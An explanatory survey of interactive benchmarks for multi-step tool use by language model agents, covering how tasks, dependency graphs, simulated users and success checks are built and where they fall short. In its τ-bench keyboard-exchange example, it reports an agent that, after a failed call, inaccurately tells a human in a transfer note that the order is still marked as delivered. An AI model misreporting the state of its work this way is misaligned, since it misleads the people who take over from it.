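# Evaluating multi-step tool use by language model agents in interactive benchmarks

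## What does an interactive benchmark of multi-step tool use consist of?

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop where it can call tools, such as a database query or a flight-booking function, and read the results. An interactive benchmark of tool use is a collection of tasks for such agents. Each task has a small working environment, such as the order records of an invented shop, which the agent's calls change. When the agent has finished, a program checks what it achieved. Researchers and companies use the scores to compare models and to estimate whether an agent could handle work in which one action depends on the result of an earlier one.

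The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition centers on independence, while Anthropic's centers on a model's control over its own process and tools. Benchmarks of tool use need only the narrow sense of a model using tools in a loop.

### Tool calls, the loop and the harness

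A tool call is a request by the model to run a named function with stated arguments. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, an application offers the model a tool named `weather_current`, along with a sentence on its purpose and a schema (a formal list of the arguments it takes). The model writes a call to that tool with two arguments, the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial". A program outside the model runs the function and returns a line of text reporting 68°F and partly cloudy skies, which the model reads before writing anything further.

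The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a program publish a list of tools. Any application that runs a model can then fetch the list and call the tools. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

Most tasks need more than one tool call, so the model and its tools take turns. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and influential description of this loop. At each step the model may write a thought, which is free text that changes nothing outside the model, or an action, which goes to the environment. The environment returns an observation after each action, and everything so far becomes the context for the next step. On questions that required two or more Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a string on it or finish with an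 answer. Google's PaLM-540B, with six worked examples in its prompt, gave exactly the expected answer to 27.4% of the questions when it wrote thoughts and 25.7% when it did not. Access to tools did not guarantee better answers, since the model scored 29.4% when it reasoned without them.

ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reported experiments that traced this success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. That criticism applies to how the prompts are written and not to the loop of call and observation, which later benchmarks use as standard.

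Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write a single tool call as Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′) in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*. Running tool d with arguments u in environment state s produces feedback f and a new state s′. The agent reads f but does not automatically see s′, so it may learn of a change only when a later call reads the altered data or fails because of the change.

The harness is the program that runs the loop. It supplies the prompt and the tools, runs the tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which sets up the tasks, records the runs and grades them. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Benchmarks can use the same harness and tools for every model, as *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does for its 191 tasks, so that differences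 in behavior come from the models.

A run is multi-step if it contains several tool calls, and multi-hop if a later call needs something that an earlier one returned or changed. Looking up the weather in San Francisco and then in Tokyo is multi-step but not multi-hop, since either call could go first. Finding a customer's latest order and then canceling it is multi-hop, because the cancellation needs the order number. "Multi-turn" refers to conversation. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for runs in which the agent also exchanges messages with a user, and reserves "multi-step" for runs in which the agent works with tools alone.

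### Static and interactive tests

A static test of tool use takes the fewest resources because it runs no tools. The model receives a request and a list of tools and writes its calls, and a program compares them with a reference answer. Lassiter and Bent describe one such test, MultiCAT-Bench, in which a response is correct if every tool and parameter matches the reference or, when the request needs no tool, if the model makes no call. The comparison is quick and repeatable, and it can show whether the model chose the wrong tool or gave the wrong arguments.

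The method is poorly suited to chains of dependent calls. The second call may need an order number that only the first can return, so the test's designers must either write the intermediate results into the prompt or leave such chains out. The model also never faces the consequences of its own mistakes. A strict comparison can reject a sensible detour, such as finding a customer by name after a search by email address has failed.

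An interactive test executes each call and gives the agent the real result, including any error message. In one published run from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer gave an email address that was not on file, and the lookup returned "user not found". The agent asked for a name and zip code, called a different lookup tool and carried on. The run still failed, because the agent could not pick the right desk lamp from a long product list. Interaction lets an agent recover from errors, but it also lets an early mistake spoil the steps that follow, as Anthropic points out. Interactive tests also cost more to run. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.38 per retail task for a GPT-4o agent and another $0.23 for the model that played the customer.

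### The parts of a task

τ-bench comes from the company Sierra and covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Its retail half has the parts that most interactive benchmarks share.

The starting state is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot open the database directly but has fifteen tools: seven change the database, six read from it, one calculates and one transfers the customer to a human. Each tool is an ordinary Python function, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect. The agent also receives a policy, a few pages of rules about what it may do for customers. The tools enforce some of these rules by returning an error, but no tool checks the others. For example, the airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, and the agent must work out the correct allowance from the customer's membership tier and cabin.

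A second language model (GPT-4 in the original version) simulates the user, a customer with a goal. Its instruction describes who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. The agent has no access to this instruction and has to get the information through conversation. The simulated user receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Because the model generates the customer's messages anew in each run, two runs of the same task can differ, and repeated runs can measure how consistently an agent succeeds. The simulated user can also misstate details of its instruction or agree to a poor suggestion, which may lower the agent's score.

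The last component is a test of success. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final database state, and stored the changes that lead to it. After the run, a program compares the actual database with that target and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. Extra lookups and unusual phrasing do not lower the reward.

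### One run, from request to verdict

In the first task in the retail set, a customer named Yusuf Rossi has received his order and wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard has RGB backlighting, he will take one without a backlight. According to the instruction, he wants everything dealt with "in one go". The target is a single exchange call that lists both items.

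In the published run, with GPT-4o as the agent, the customer begins by giving his order number and mentioning "a couple of exchanges". The agent must first confirm his identity. The customer declines to share an email address but gives his name and zip code, which the agent uses to look up his user ID. When the agent asks for details, he describes only the keyboard.

The agent now calls `get_order_details` with the order number. The result lists five items with their product numbers and gives the order's status as "delivered". The agent passes the keyboard's product number to `get_product_details`, which returns every version of the keyboard with its price and availability. The version the customer asked for is out of stock. The agent offers two alternatives, and the customer picks the one with no backlight, at $269.16. These calls form a chain with two hops, because the order record supplies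 the product number and the product record supplies the item number that the exchange requires. The identity check is a step but not a hop, since no later call uses the user ID, and it comes first only because the policy requires it.

The agent makes its mistake at the next step. Under the policy, an exchange tool works only once per order, and the agent must collect all the items beforehand. The customer has mentioned a couple of exchanges, but the agent asks him to confirm only the keyboard and makes the call once he agrees. The tool accepts the call, books a refund of $3.17 and changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

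The customer now brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable model in stock, obtains his confirmation and calls the exchange tool a second time. The tool returns the error "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". Its code permits exchanges only for orders with the status "delivered", and the agent's first exchange has changed that status. The result of the first call showed the new status, but the agent transfers the customer to a human and insists in a note that the order is marked as delivered.

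The agent fails because the final database contains one exchange and the target contains two. Every call before the first exchange was correct, and that exchange was valid and something the customer wanted. The agent made it at the wrong time, which was detectable only because the environment kept track of the agent's actions. Yao and colleagues concede that the simulated customer contributed to the error by approving the single exchange without knowing the rule, but they argue that real customers don't know such rules either.

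### When the user has tools too

In τ-bench, only the agent can act on the environment, but in technical support the customer has to restart the device or change a setting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. The agent works on the company's customer records and the user works on a mock phone, and each sees only part of the environment. An action on one side can affect the other. For example, if the agent enables roaming in the company's system, the customer's phone can then roam.

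The telecom tasks are built from small faults. Each fault has a setup function that creates it, for instance by switching on airplane mode, a solution function that repairs it, and an assertion function that tests whether the phone has service again. A program combines these faults into 2,285 larger tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114.

| Part of the task | τ-bench, retail | τ²-bench, telecom |
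|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers and a faulty mock phone |
| Agent's tools | 7 that write, 8 others | 6 that write, 7 that read |
| User's tools | none | 15 that write, 15 that read |
| Test of success | final database matches the target; messages contain the required facts | assertion functions hold in the final state |
| Tasks | 115 | 114 |

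Tying the simulated user to a phone also made it more reliable. Barres and colleagues found that the telecom user had an error rate of 16% and a critical error rate of 6%. The rates were 40% and 12% for the retail user, which has only written instructions to follow. When they ran the telecom tasks without a user and gave the agent all the tools, the 2025 models' pass rates were about 20 percentage points higher, so much of the difficulty was in guiding the user rather than in working out the repair.

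### A short history

According to Xu and colleagues, early research mainly tested whether a model could select and execute one correct call. API-Bank and ToolBench date from 2023 (two separate projects used the name ToolBench that year), and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests calls in several programming languages, became widely used in 2024. Its third version added multi-turn tests, some with a missing parameter or function. τ-bench, which uses simulated customers and written policies, followed in June 2024, and τ²-bench a year later. Meanwhile, MCP was making many real tools available. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025, and several groups built benchmarks on real MCP servers in 2025 and 2026. Simulated customers are still used, for example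 in *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers a range of service domains.

Scores have risen a good deal since the original τ-bench experiments in 2024, when the best model, GPT-4o, passed about 61% of retail runs and 35% of airline runs. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the retail, airline and telecom tasks into Japanese and repaired some faulty ones. On this version, Claude Fable 5 passed 84.5% of retail runs, 90.7% of airline runs and 99.4% of telecom runs. The two sets of figures give only a rough measure of progress, because the language, the simulated user and some of the tasks differ. In telecom, a better model could now score only slightly higher.

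## What makes one tool call depend on another?

In the keyboard exchange, the agent needed the results of two lookups before it could make the exchange. Researchers describe such requirements with a dependency graph, which shows tool calls as points and draws an arrow wherever one call needs another. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write the graph as G = (C, E), where C is the set of tool calls in a solution and E contains a link (A, B) if call B depends on the result of call A. The arguments of a dependent call are a = φ(x, o₁, …, oₘ), a function of the user's request x and the results o₁, …, oₘ of the calls it depends on. If E is empty, the calls can run in any order or all at once. The links never form a loop, because a call cannot depend on its own result, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

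The depth of a graph is the number of calls on its longest chain. Some papers count the links instead, which gives a number one lower. The width is the largest number of calls that do not depend on each other, directly or indirectly. A graph branches where several calls depend on the same result, and it merges where one call depends on several results.

An agent that makes one call at a time always produces an ordered list, even if half of the calls could have gone in any order, so the trajectory alone does not show the dependency graph. Someone has to decide what counts as a dependency and then work out which calls depended on which.

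### Four kinds of dependency

In the most familiar kind of dependency, a later call uses an earlier call's result as an argument. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 1,800 tasks built from such nested calls. One task asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The reference solution computes the area of the square, divides it by 2, divides the result by π and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564 feet. Each call has a label, which later calls use in place of the number. A model can therefore write the entire chain before any of it runs, which avoids the difficulty that static tests have with dependent calls.

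The wording of a user's request can determine whether one tool call depends on another. In an example from *Graph RAG-Tool Fusion* (2025), the agent needs a current-date tool if the user says "tomorrow" but not if the user says 12/25/2025.

A result can also matter without appearing in any later call. Suppose a user names two hotels and asks the agent to book the one with better reviews. The agent has to read the reviews first, but the booking call contains only a hotel name that the user already supplied. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nested sequences, in which one call's output goes directly into the next, from multi-hop queries, in which the agent may only have to interpret an earlier result, tell similar records apart or select an action. The function φ can express the hotel choice because it may be any function of the reviews. A program that only matches output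 fields to input fields would miss this dependency.

A call can also depend on changes that earlier calls made to the environment. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), the tool `send_message` works only if the phone's cellular service is on, and the agent can turn the service on only if low battery mode is off. If the phone starts in low battery mode without service, the agent has to turn off low battery mode and then turn on the service before it can send the message. None of these three calls uses anything that another returned, so a graph of output-to-input links would have an empty E, and any order would wrongly appear to work. An action can also rule out a later one, as the first exchange in the keyboard run ruled out the second.

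Finally, a result can determine which calls the agent makes, and therefore the set C itself. An agent might request a refund if the airline has canceled a flight, and otherwise change the passenger's seat. In the hotel case, by contrast, the agent makes a booking either way and only the name changes. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) allows for this kind of dependence by letting links represent control-flow constraints as well as data. A graph drawn from one finished run shows only the branch the agent took.

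These distinctions affect which calls an agent can safely run at the same time. *ParaAgent* (2026) has a language model sort pairs of tools into four groups: the later tool needs a value from the earlier one, it needs a state that the earlier one creates, the two merely tend to appear in that order, or they are independent. Two tools that both take a city named by the user count as independent. The scheme has no group for pairs in which the earlier result only informs a choice about the later call. Since the user's request already names both hotels, the booking would probably fall into the third group, and an agent relying on that label could book before reading the reviews.

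### A worked example

*The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the difference in elevation between San Francisco and Green Bay, then adds the driving distance between them. The full task takes six tool calls.

| Call | Needs the result of | Earliest round |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinates of San Francisco | – | 1 |
| 2. Coordinates of Green Bay | – | 1 |
| 3. Elevation of San Francisco (16 m) | 1 | 2 |
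| 4. Elevation of Green Bay (177 m) | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Driving distance | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 6. Difference in elevation (161 m) | 3 and 4 | 3 |

The graph has six links: 1→3, 2→4, 1→5, 2→5, 3→6 and 4→6. It branches at calls 1 and 2, because two later calls use the coordinates from each, and it merges at calls 5 and 6. The longest chains, such as 1→3→6, contain three calls, so the depth is 3. The width is also 3, because calls 3, 4 and 5 do not depend on one another.

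Without call 5, the other five calls have six valid orders, because call 6 must come last, call 1 must precede call 3, and call 2 must precede call 4. Call 5 can then go anywhere after both calls 1 and 2. Four of the six orders start with calls 1 and 2, in either order, which gives call 5 four possible places. In the other two orders, it has three. The total is 4 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 22 valid orders, out of 720 ways to arrange six calls.

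If the harness lets the model request several calls at once, the agent can finish in three rounds: calls 1 and 2, then 3, 4 and 5, then 6. The number of rounds cannot be smaller than the depth. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls a step multi-threaded if it contains at least two calls with no dependency between them, as the first two rounds here do.

The links also show how far a mistake can spread. Wrong coordinates for San Francisco would spoil calls 3, 5 and 6, whereas a wrong elevation would spoil only call 6.

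The number of calls in a task is a poor guide to how the calls depend on one another. The table compares the example with two other six-call tasks: looking up the weather in six cities, and a chain in which each call after the first needs the previous call's result.

| Task with six calls | Links | Depth | Width | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in six cities | 0 | 1 | 6 | 720 |
| Elevation and driving distance | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
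| Single chain | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

A task with fewer calls can be deeper. The reference solution to the poster problem has four calls and a depth of 4, while the six calls about San Francisco and Green Bay have a depth of 3.

### What structures do benchmarks test?

In the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, no call depends on another, as Popescu and colleagues point out. "Simple" and "Multiple" tasks each require one call, but "Multiple" tasks offer more than one tool. "Parallel" tasks require several independent calls to one function, and "Parallel-Multiple" tasks require independent calls to several functions. A model can therefore do well on all four types without using the result of one call in another.

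NESTFUL consists of nested calls. Its 1,415 mathematics tasks average 5.1 calls, while its 446 coding tasks average only 2.1, or about one link between calls. Questions in the multi-hop part of VAKRA can have two to five hops, but they average 2.04 calls, so nearly all of the 869 test questions must have exactly two. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) deliberately separates two workflow shapes in its benchmark, which has 132 linear cases and 132 with forks and joins.

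Lu, Liu and Dong (2025), in *OrchDAG*, go further and set the height and width of each graph before writing the task. Each link joins an output field of one tool to an input field of another, and the two fields often have different names, so the model has to understand what they contain. The graphs can also span two turns of conversation. If the user's second request is unrelated to the first, a new graph begins. If the second request builds on earlier results, the new graph contains links to calls from the previous turn. If a call has failed, for instance because it timed out, the new graph is the unfinished part of the old one, and the agent should reuse the results it already has.

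In their main comparison of models, Lu and colleagues asked each model to write down the graph. GPT-4o got it right in 18% of attempts without worked examples and 24% with three, while Claude 4 got it right in 15% and 22%. These scores are low for graphs with an average height of 2.7 and an average width of 3.1, even though the models date from 2024 and 2025. The scores measure planning, and a model that writes a poor graph might still correct itself once it sees real results.

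Kim and colleagues argue that most benchmarks have too little branching. They extracted graphs from the reference solutions of six benchmarks and found that the share of tasks that were simple chains ranged from 55% in NESTFUL to 100% in ToolBench and ToolHop, with TaskBench at 94%. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, was also at 100%, but this is weaker evidence because GAIA has no structured reference solutions and Kim and colleagues treated its annotators' step counts as chains.

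The Amazing Agent Race is a benchmark that sends an agent through Wikipedia. The agent receives a starting page, 19 tools and a riddle that doesn't name the pages or tools it will need. At each stop, the agent finds a fact on a page, runs a chain of tools or transforms an earlier number, for example into the next prime. At the end it combines the values into a single digit. Some tasks branch in "diamonds", where the agent finds a place, obtains two independent facts about it, such as its elevation and the number of nearby points of interest, and then combines them. The benchmark has 600 tasks with diamonds and 800 without.

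| Benchmark | What links the calls | Size of a typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, single-turn | nothing | one call, or several independent ones |
| NESTFUL | results that fill arguments | 5.1 calls in mathematics, 2.1 in coding |
| VAKRA, multi-hop part | results that fill arguments or inform choices | 2.04 calls, at most 5 |
| M³-Bench | results and files from earlier steps | about 3 steps with 2 calls each |
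| OrchDAG | output fields that fill input fields, also across turns | height 2.7, width 3.1 |
| The Amazing Agent Race, with diamonds | facts from pages and results from tools | 22 stops with 12 tool calls |

In tests by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 visited 60% of the required pages on linear tasks but 43% on tasks with diamonds. The share of tool chains for which it called all the expected tools hardly changed (66% and 68%). Kim and colleagues conclude that finding the right page is the weak point and that linear benchmarks cannot show it. However, the weakness appeared in their own linear tasks with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, where failures to find pages accounted for 31% of runs, more than three times as many as failures to use tools. The tasks with diamonds are also longer, at 22 stops against 15, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of branching.

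Better evidence for their view comes from runs in which the agent had visited at least 80% of the pages and completed at least 80% of the tool chains. In those runs, Codex with GPT-5.4 gave the right final answer in 50% of linear tasks but only 32% of tasks with diamonds. This suggests that merging results is a separate difficulty, although the 32% figure comes from 60 tasks, and those tasks had more values to combine.

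The labels in published comparisons don't reliably show how a benchmark's tool calls depend on one another. Zhou and colleagues list MCP-Bench, a 2025 benchmark on live servers, as multi-hop, but Naik and colleagues list it as neither nested nor multi-hop. Naik and colleagues also say that τ-bench has no nested sequences, yet in the keyboard run the agent passed a product number from the order record directly to the next lookup.

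### One task, several valid graphs

Most of these graphs come from a single reference solution, and a task may have other solutions. In the poster problem, an agent could multiply 2 by π while it computes the area of the square, then divide the area by that product and take the square root. This gives the same answer and still takes four calls, but the depth is now 3 and the calls have two valid orders. Depth is therefore a property of a solution, and the depth of a task is the smallest depth among all its valid solutions. A reference solution gives only an upper limit on the task's depth.

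Alternative solutions are common. On NESTFUL, GPT-4o reproduced the reference sequence exactly in 28% of tasks but reached the right answer in 60%, so it succeeded with different calls in at least 32% of tasks. Basu and colleagues attribute such gaps to alternative routes, though an exact comparison would also reject trivial differences, such as two factors in reverse order.

Agents may be able to bypass some of the dependencies in a reference graph. In The Amazing Agent Race, many tool calls are supposed to depend on a fact from a Wikipedia page. Kim and colleagues found that in 14% to 21% of runs on tasks with diamonds, the agent gave the correct digit after visiting fewer than 30% of the required pages. It had often guessed the place from the riddle and called the map tools directly. One agent solved a task with 35 stops after visiting about one of the eleven required pages. Such shortcuts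 made up 45% to 58% of the correct answers on these tasks, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent followed the chain. Some correct digits will also be luck, since a random guess is right one time in ten.

One remedy is to build the graph from facts instead of calls. For *Beyond Task Success*, several people solved each task independently, and annotators merged their findings into an "evidence graph". Its points are claims that a program can check, such as the total on a receipt, and its links show which claims support which. The agent can satisfy the point for that total by reading it from the image, extracting it with text recognition or writing a script. It does not have to reach every point. If the task asks only for a grand total, the agent can add up the items directly and skip the subtotals in the reference solution. The graphs take a lot of labor to build, with 11,846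 points in total, or about 62 per task. They also cover only the routes that the annotators thought of, so an agent that explores usefully in some other way may get no credit for those calls.

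## How are tasks built so that they need every step?

A task needs a tool call if an agent could not succeed without that call's result, except by luck. A dependency graph cannot guarantee this, because the agent may have another source for the same information, as with the shortcuts in The Amazing Agent Race. Benchmark builders therefore have to create a chain of dependent calls and block the ways around it. They can start from a question, existing tools or the graph itself.

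### Writing tools to fit a question

If researchers collect tools first and then write requests for them, the tools may have little to do with one another. For *ToolHop*, Ye, Du and colleagues (2025) started with questions instead. They took these from MoreHopQA, a public dataset in which every question divides into at least three smaller ones with known answers, and created a tool for each smaller question.

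One question asks on which day of the week the English inventor of the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born. The agent has to find the inventor (Herbert Akroyd Stuart), his date of birth (28 January 1864) and the day of the week (Thursday). With help from GPT-4o, Ye and colleagues built the tools in three stages. They first drafted a description of each tool, such as `inventor_lookup`, which takes a company and an invention. They then made the tools more complicated, mainly by adding optional arguments such as a patent number, which raised the average number of arguments from 3.49 to 5.91. Finally, they generated code for each tool and required it to return the known answer to its part of the question.

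Ye and colleagues built 995 questions and 3,912 tools. The questions need exactly that many tools in total, so no two questions share a tool. The researchers know each question's answer and the length of its chain in advance, and the tools run locally, so no outside service can change the results.

The tools are less realistic than their descriptions. In the code that Ye and colleagues print for `inventor_lookup`, Stuart's name is hard-coded rather than looked up. If such a function returned its stored answer whatever arguments it received, an agent could skip the earlier steps. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk with error messages for invalid arguments and a check of the generated code. Their task definition also includes one tool per step and no distractor tools, so an agent could infer the number of steps by counting the tools.

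### Chaining existing database queries

To build VAKRA, Naik and colleagues started with BIRD-SQL, a public collection of databases with more than 12,000 questions about them. Each question comes with a database query that answers it. The team turned these queries into over 8,000 APIs (functions that a program can call) in 62 domains, such as airlines, hockey and restaurants.

To build multi-hop tasks, Naik and colleagues identify the people, places and things that each query takes in or returns. They link two queries when the first returns something the second requires. For instance, a query that returns a film's director could lead to one that takes a director's name. A program follows these links and selects chains of one, two or three hops, with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. A language model then merges the questions along each chain into one. A second model judges whether the merged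 question needs every hop, sounds natural and has an answer that follows from the tools' results. Questions that still fail after two rewrites are discarded.

The data come from real databases, and the agent has to choose from all the tools in a domain, 116 on average and 328 in the largest. The tools run locally, so the same call always returns the same result. The merged question is the weak point. A link shows that two queries can be connected, but not that anyone would want to connect them. One of the hundred or so other tools may also return the answer directly.

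### Designing tasks around live services

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *MCP-Bench* on 28 live MCP servers with 250 tools in total. They had OpenAI's o4-mini look for chains in which one tool's output fits the next tool's input, then write tasks based on those chains. They kept only tasks that scored at least 9 out of 10 for solvability and 5 out of 10 for usefulness. These were then rewritten as conversational requests that leave out the tool names and the steps. People also inspected the tasks. The final set has 56 tasks that use one server, 30 that use two and 18 that use three. Each task also comes with ten distractor servers, which add more than 100 tools.

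In one task, the user wants a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver. The agent has to find suitable parks in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, pick the three with the shortest drives, and then look up alerts, weather, visitor center hours and campsites for each. The later lookups depend on the choice of parks but not on one another, so much of the work adds steps without lengthening the chain of dependent steps.

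These requests and tools are closer to everyday use than those of ToolHop or VAKRA, but Wang and colleagues have less control over them. The depth of a task depends on o4-mini's analysis of the tools. Live services can also return different results from month to month. A fixed answer would go out of date, so a language model judges the runs instead. The judge receives o4-mini's analysis as a reference, so a mistake in the design can carry over into the grading.

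The solvability score measures whether the tools are sufficient for the task, not whether the task requires all of them. The single-server tasks also cover every server, including some with only one tool, such as Movie Recommender. On those servers, every call in a chain must be to the same tool.

### Generating an artificial graph

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, gave up most of this realism to gain control. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates new tasks at test time. The experimenter chooses the number of required functions, the depth of the graph, and the number and type of distractor tools. The program first lays out a chain of the chosen depth that ends in the target value. It then adds the other required functions to supply input to functions already in the graph, so that each one contributes to the target. Some distractor tools accept the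 output of a required function but don't contribute to the target, while others have no connection to the required functions.

The agent sees the functions but not the graph. In one example, it has to find the value of a variable called `bujxye` and knows only that `mfmjsy` is 731. The function `func_yep` accepts `mfmjsy` and returns a variable with the labels `type_beo` and `subtype_dej`. To continue, the agent must find a function whose input has the same two labels. Maekawa and colleagues used matching labels because the tasks were too easy when connected functions used the same variable name.

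Every variable has a random three-digit value, and a function returns the correct output only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no error message. The agent may make at most twice the minimum number of calls, which leaves little room for trial and error.

Maekawa and colleagues argue that the tasks preserve the essential difficulty of real ones. In their example, a user wants a sightseeing tour near a hotel and a taxi an hour after the tour ends. The agent needs the hotel's location to search for tours and the tour's details to book the taxi. An agent with unfamiliar tools must work out similar dependencies from the tools' descriptions.

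However, the descriptions of real tools help a model plan because they refer to familiar things, such as hotels that have addresses and taxis that need a pickup time. The name `func_yep` gives no such help. Real tools also often return an error when an argument is wrong, so the agent can try another route. An equally deep chain of real tools may therefore be easier than a low score on FuncBenchGen suggests. FuncBenchGen's tasks also have no conditions or loops, which Maekawa and colleagues leave to future work.

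### Can the agent skip a step?

An agent can skip a step if the model learned the answer in training. To measure this, Ye and colleagues gave 14 models the ToolHop questions under three conditions: no tools, optional tools, and tools they were instructed to use. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No tools | Tools optional | Tools required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
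| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9 | 38.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.1 | 45.2 | 39.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.1 | 44.7 | 38.1 |
| Average of 14 models | 19.8 | 32.8 | 32.1 |

The models answered about a fifth of the questions without any tools. Such questions could account for up to 47% of GPT-4o's correct answers in the condition with required tools, and up to 95% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. These are upper limits because a model may get different questions right in the two conditions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could probably answer more of the questions without tools.

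The condition without tools shows whether a model needs any tools, but not whether it needs each one. A model might know who invented the engine but not when he was born, or it might work out without a tool that 28 January 1864 was a Thursday. A more precise test would withhold one tool at a time and check whether the agent still succeeds.

Other benchmarks make it harder to rely on memory. In one MCP-Bench task, the user asks about the mechanisms of resistance in a drug-resistant melanoma, and also asks for the five most influential papers of the past year and the trials now recruiting patients. A model may well know the general mechanisms, but it cannot have memorized results that appeared after its training. On VAKRA, Naik and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS-120B tended to answer from memory when a question required a single document search. Their grader checks what the tools returned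 as well as the answer, so a correct answer alone does not pass.

A step is also unnecessary if one tool returns everything. ToolHop's `inventor_lookup` is described as providing "detailed historical information", and a real service of that kind would probably return Stuart's date of birth along with his name, which would make the second lookup unnecessary. In the printed code, however, the basic record contains only the inventor, the company and the invention, so the second lookup is still needed.

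VAKRA's hardest tasks combine database tools with document searches, but a single source might answer the whole question. To prevent this, Naik and colleagues had a language model remove every document that could answer a database question. They also discarded document questions that the database tools could answer. These filters do not rule out a shortcut from one database tool to another. Ruling that out depends on the model that judges whether a question needs every hop.

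Finally, the agent can guess the answer. A guess has a one in seven chance of being right if the answer is a day of the week, but only one in 900 if it is a three-digit number, as in FuncBenchGen. Guessing an intermediate value there is no easier, and a wrong guess produces another plausible number rather than an error that would help the agent correct it.

### What did people find when they checked the questions?

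Naik and colleagues also had three annotators rate 120 of VAKRA's questions, 60 from the multi-hop set and 60 from the set that includes documents. The annotators scored each question from 1 to 4 on whether it stayed faithful to the parts it was merged from, was logically consistent, avoided giving away an answer and contained enough information. For the set with documents, they also rated the documents and their connection to the database calls. Questions with an average score above 3 counted as high-quality, and 87% of the multi-hop questions and 96% of those with documents met this standard.

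These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. A multi-hop question that states its own answer would score 1 for leakage, but if it scored 4 on each of the other three criteria, it would average 3.25 and still count as high-quality. The criteria also don't cover whether a different tool could make a hop unnecessary.

The annotators gave identical ratings 77% of the time for the multi-hop set and 90% for the set with documents. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the multi-hop questions, kappa was 0.33 for leakage, 0.31 for sufficient information, and close to zero for the other two criteria. For the set with documents, it was slightly below zero on all four. Kappa can be low even when annotators are careful, because if nearly every question deserves a 4, they will often agree by chance. Still,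 the study provides little evidence that they could reliably identify the bad questions.

### Has the model seen the task before?

A task is contaminated if the model has seen it or its answer before the test, or can find the answer online during the test. ToolHop and VAKRA both draw on public datasets that include answers. Naik and colleagues kept the original BIRD-SQL questions in VAKRA's practice set separate from those in its test set, so adjusting an agent on the practice set does not expose it to the test questions. The model may still have seen the originals in its training data. Merging questions offers some protection, because the combined question is new even if the model has seen its parts.

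Generating new tasks for each test is a stronger defense against memorization. Maekawa and colleagues create the functions and values only when a test begins, so no model can have memorized the answer to a particular task. They infer this from the design and do not measure how much contamination affects other benchmarks. A developer could still train a model on thousands of tasks from the public generator. Practice with the format might then raise the model's score without improving its use of real tools.

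### How many tasks have long chains?

The stated length of VAKRA's chains varies. IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* says the multi-hop tasks require 3 to 7 dependent calls. Naik and colleagues give the same range in the introduction to their published code, but further down they describe the multi-hop questions as chains of 1 to 3 APIs. Their paper gives a range of 2 to 5, but the 869 test questions average only 2.04 calls.

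The average limits how many of the chains can be long, because it implies about 1,773 calls in total, only 35 more than if every question needed exactly two. If every question needs at least two calls, fewer than 40 (under 5%) need three or more. Some questions may need only one, however. Naik and colleagues included 790 of the 869 questions in an analysis of how well models transfer values between calls. If the other 79 need a single call, the number needing three or more could be higher, but still below 120 (14%).

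| Benchmark | Tasks by number of calls in the longest chain |
|---|---|
| ToolHop | 428 with three, 353 with four, 136 with five, 10 with six, 68 with seven |
| VAKRA, multi-hop test set | at least 670 with two, fewer than 120 with three to five |
| MCP-Bench | no set length; agents may take up to 20 rounds |
| FuncBenchGen, ten required functions | 50 at each depth from two to ten |

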